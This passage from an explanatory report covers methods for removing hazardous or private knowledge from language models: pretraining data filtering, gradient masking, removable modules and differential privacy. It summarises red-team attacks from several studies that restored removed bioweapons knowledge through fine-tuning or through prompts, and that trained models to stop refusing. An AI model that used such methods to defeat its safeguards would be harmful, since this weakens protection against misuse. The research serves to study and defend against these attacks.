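Although a model isn't a database, Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can treat its training set like one and delete documents from it. Filtering does this for a whole subject before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It isn't unlearning, because there is no trained model to change yet. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, filtered out knowledge related to biological weapons in five steps:

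1. They defined the subject with 24,453 scientific documents from the forget set of WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed the key terms in them.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two stayed in the training set. This cleared 91.58% of the documents for the main stage of pretraining.
3. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to concern the unwanted subject. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 documents, including harmless biology texts.
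4. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and kept the rest.
5. They trained a new model on the filtered data, repeating a little of it so that the model saw as much text as an unfiltered one.

The second check is meant to keep harmless documents from being removed. A leaflet about covering coughs may mention pathogens often enough for the word search to flag it, but the classifier should let it through.

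Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computation used in training. It took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost around $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. The cost depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so filtering would be an even smaller share of the computation for a larger model. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, 27 times as large as the one in the experiment, would cost about $160,000 to filter at the same rate. Cost, the roundtable's third reason for blocking, therefore hardly applies to removal before training.

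The first reason, that the data is hard to find, also applies less strongly. A developer removing one woman's address has to find the particular pages that contain it, but a developer filtering out a whole subject can delete more than necessary and accept some mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of its filter at 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not hazardous.

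### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed every document that failed the word search, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which used higher-quality text. Their weak filter removed the same documents in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%.

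The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of ability outside biology. When the researchers asked the WMDP biology questions without showing the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, training that scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up. These tests alone would give a developer little reason to choose one method over the other.

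The researchers attacked the weights by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after training, which usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of those earlier safeguards, wore off quickly even after training on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a user could disable it by accident. Training on the same text did not affect what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

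O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone with the skill and equipment for 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A set of real weapons documents might cost more and require rarer expertise, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

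The filtered models could still use knowledge that someone supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats that were easy to answer with the abstract of a particular paper and hard without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which confirms the objection that a user can put missing knowledge back through the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, but none of the models resisted it when the researchers combined it with further training.

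Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information from a few documents to explain a laboratory technique, but can be rude without having read any particular document. If they are right, developers would still need refusal training or output filters to address insults and harassment.

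### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reported its own experiment in August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognizing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. Anthropic instead used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

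The filtered model answered 30.8% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Since guessing would score 25%, the share of the advantage over guessing that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

Anthropic reports that filtering the training data reduced the model's knowledge of hazardous subjects by 33%. The unfiltered model knew so little about them that this was a drop of less than three percentage points. Performance did not get significantly worse in general knowledge, coding or prose, or in ordinary chemistry and biology, which suffered most when the filter was too strict. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized and did not test whether further training would restore the removed knowledge.

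One result shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training on its output. When Anthropic added the more accurate Sonnet classifier as a second check, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues had measured the classifier's accuracy on documents written by language models, and they think real web pages may have been too different for that accuracy to carry over.

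OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, a model it released. It reused the filters for weapons-related text that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

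This contradicts O'Brien and colleagues' result less than it seems to. They removed nearly every document they could find on the subject, while OpenAI left half of some datasets in place, and that half probably repeated many of the facts in the half it removed. OpenAI also compared two different models, whereas the other teams trained matching models with and without the filter. Still, the gpt-oss result is a reason not to assume that a model lacks dangerous knowledge just because its developer filtered the data.

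OpenAI did not rely on the filter when it decided to publish the weights. The version of gpt-oss that it had retrained to be more dangerous scored below o3, one of its hosted models, on all but one of its internal biology tests, and other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss on most of them. Thinking Machines made a similar comparison for Inkling. Outside testers did not find that Inkling's capabilities would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, or that its safeguards, where relevant, were meaningfully weaker than theirs. A developer who judges risk against models already available has less reason to filter once someone else has published a capable unfiltered model.

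Many companies that host their own models and block outputs also filter some data before training. Shilov and colleagues observed in December 2025 that leading developers were increasingly doing so. OpenAI still did most of its safety work on GPT-4o after pretraining because, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), filtering the data can't address harms that depend on context. For example, a nurse may need to know how a virus spreads, but an attacker could use the same knowledge to cause harm, and only the conversation can show which of them is asking. This reason for blocking is separate from the roundtable's three, and it comes from a developer.

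### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters for training data make mistakes, and those mistakes may matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that it took about as many bad documents to influence a large model as a small one. A filter that misses one bad document in 100 could therefore leave enough of them in a very large training set to influence the model.

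Their alternative, selective gradient masking, lets the model train on the unwanted subject but collects what it learns in a small set of weights reserved for the purpose. Suppose the subject is biology. The program treats each document according to its label:

- For a biology document, it updates only the reserved weights.
- For a document that is clearly about something else, it switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them.
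- For an uncertain document, it trains all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The third rule matters most when labelling misses some biology documents. Once the reserved weights have started to specialize in biology, they also respond most strongly to these unlabelled documents and absorb most of what the model learns from them.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabeled text remains in a model after removal. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. The remaining knowledge shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but all these models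 are tiny by current standards.

In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. They compared this masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter deleted only articles classified as biology, while the strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. It needed 5–6% more computation than a normally trained model to reach the same general performance.

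Even the weak filter made the model worse at the neighbouring subjects. Removing information before training can therefore cause the kind of loss that RMU, which disrupts a model's activations, caused in virology. The roundtable's second reason for blocking holds for subjects close to the removed one, even when general abilities are unaffected.

The team then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model with nothing removed. The table shows how long that took.

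| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Wikipedia's biology articles made up about 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens (3.7%). To restore the knowledge in the masked model, an attacker would have needed two-thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained. After RMU, a tenth as much was enough, which is further evidence that RMU mostly hides information that is still in the weights.

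In July 2026, researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic extended the idea to several subjects at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each subject they might want to remove. Their main test used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized computer code. Each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training data, a more realistic share than biology's in the Wikipedia test.

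Deleting a module removed its subject almost as well as never training on it, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. The models also resisted relearning the subject through further training about as well as filtered models did, while a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, recovered nearly all of the removed knowledge. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, the modules isolated the subjects better than filtering did. The method worked at seven sizes up to 5 billion weights. But Roland and colleagues measured removal relative to a full model of the same size, and in absolute terms the larger models still had more knowledge of a removed subject than the smaller ones.

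One training run with four modules can produce 16 versions of a model, whereas filtering the training data would require a separate run for each version. This would change the argument about selective access, because Anthropic could keep the virology knowledge in a model for approved laboratories and delete it from the public model, or from weights it planned to publish.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes its results as preliminary, and the company has not used the method in a product and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with real tasks, and the researchers have yet to work out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic also doubts that any method can cleanly separate abilities that depend heavily on general knowledge.

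### Requests that arrive after training

Filtering and removable modules both require the developer to name the unwanted subject in advance. Developers can do this for biological weapons, but they can't know before training which people will later object to answers about themselves. If a woman finds her address in a chatbot's answers, the developer has to retrain the model, attempt approximate unlearning or block the output. With an open-weight model, even successful retraining would not change the copies people had already downloaded.

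Developers can reduce the number of such requests by masking personal details before training, as OpenAI does, and by deleting repeated copies of the same text (deduplication). Deduplication helps because models tend to memorize text that appears often in their training data. According to Gray and Smith, one of the roundtable's experts cautioned that models also memorize text for other reasons, such as its novelty. An address that appears on a single page could still end up in the weights.

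Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one document. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S)

The probabilities come from random choices during training, and the developer sets ε. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing one document can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. The page with the woman's address therefore has little effect on the finished model. Developers usually achieve this by capping each document's effect on the weights and adding random noise to every update.

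The guarantee applies to everyone in the training data without anyone having to request it, but it weakens when information appears in many documents. If the address is on 50 pages, the limit becomes e^(50 × 0.1), or about 148, which gives her almost no protection. Deduplication reduces the number of copies, though it can miss pages that give the address in different words. The cap and the noise also make it harder for the model to learn useful facts that appear in only a few documents, so stronger privacy usually means a less capable model.

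Like Achille and colleagues, some of the roundtable's experts suggested saving the data that people are most likely to want removed for a later stage of training. The developer could then remove data by returning to a checkpoint saved before that stage and repeating only that stage without the removed data. This could work well for a licensed music catalogue, which the developer knows it may have to give up when the contract ends.
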